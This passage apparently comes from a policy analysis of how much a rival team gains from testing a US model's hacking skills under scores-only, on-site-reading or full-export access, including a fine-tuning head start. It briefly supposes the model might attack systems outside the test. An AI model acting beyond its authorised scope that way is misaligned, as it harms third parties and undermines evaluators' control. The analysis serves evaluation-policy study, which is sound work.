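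For a public model, scores only and on-site reading therefore give the rival little it couldn't already get, apart from a few answers that the developer's outside safeguards would normally block. A full export adds many more of those answers and 52,000 reasoning traces that no customer can buy. If the developer withheld the traces and exported only text that the normal safeguards would allow, almost everything the team took home would already be for sale.

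For an unreleased model, all 52,000 answers and runs count as a loss under a full export. If the model goes on sale a month after the test, a company that fine-tunes its own model on them within days gains most of a month on its competitors. Open-weight Chinese models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a month is a substantial share of the gap, though the gain applies only to the skills tested.

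On-site reading is a more reasonable compromise for such a model. The team could find out, in time to influence the release, whether the model's successful attacks were genuine and whether it attacked anything outside the test. The main loss would be the techniques that the readers remembered.

The answer depends most on the assumption about whether the rival can get the same outputs elsewhere. Halving the number of questions reduces the exported answers and runs from 52,000 to 27,000. But if open-weight Chinese models can already handle four-fifths of the questions and tasks, only 10,400 of the 52,000 could give the rival something new. If the model itself is on sale, that number falls almost to zero, provided the developer withholds the traces and keeps its normal safeguards on.

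If the team receives only scores, the model's release date matters much less, because the team gets nothing it could use for training. It would still learn, before the developer's customers do, how well an unreleased American model can hack.
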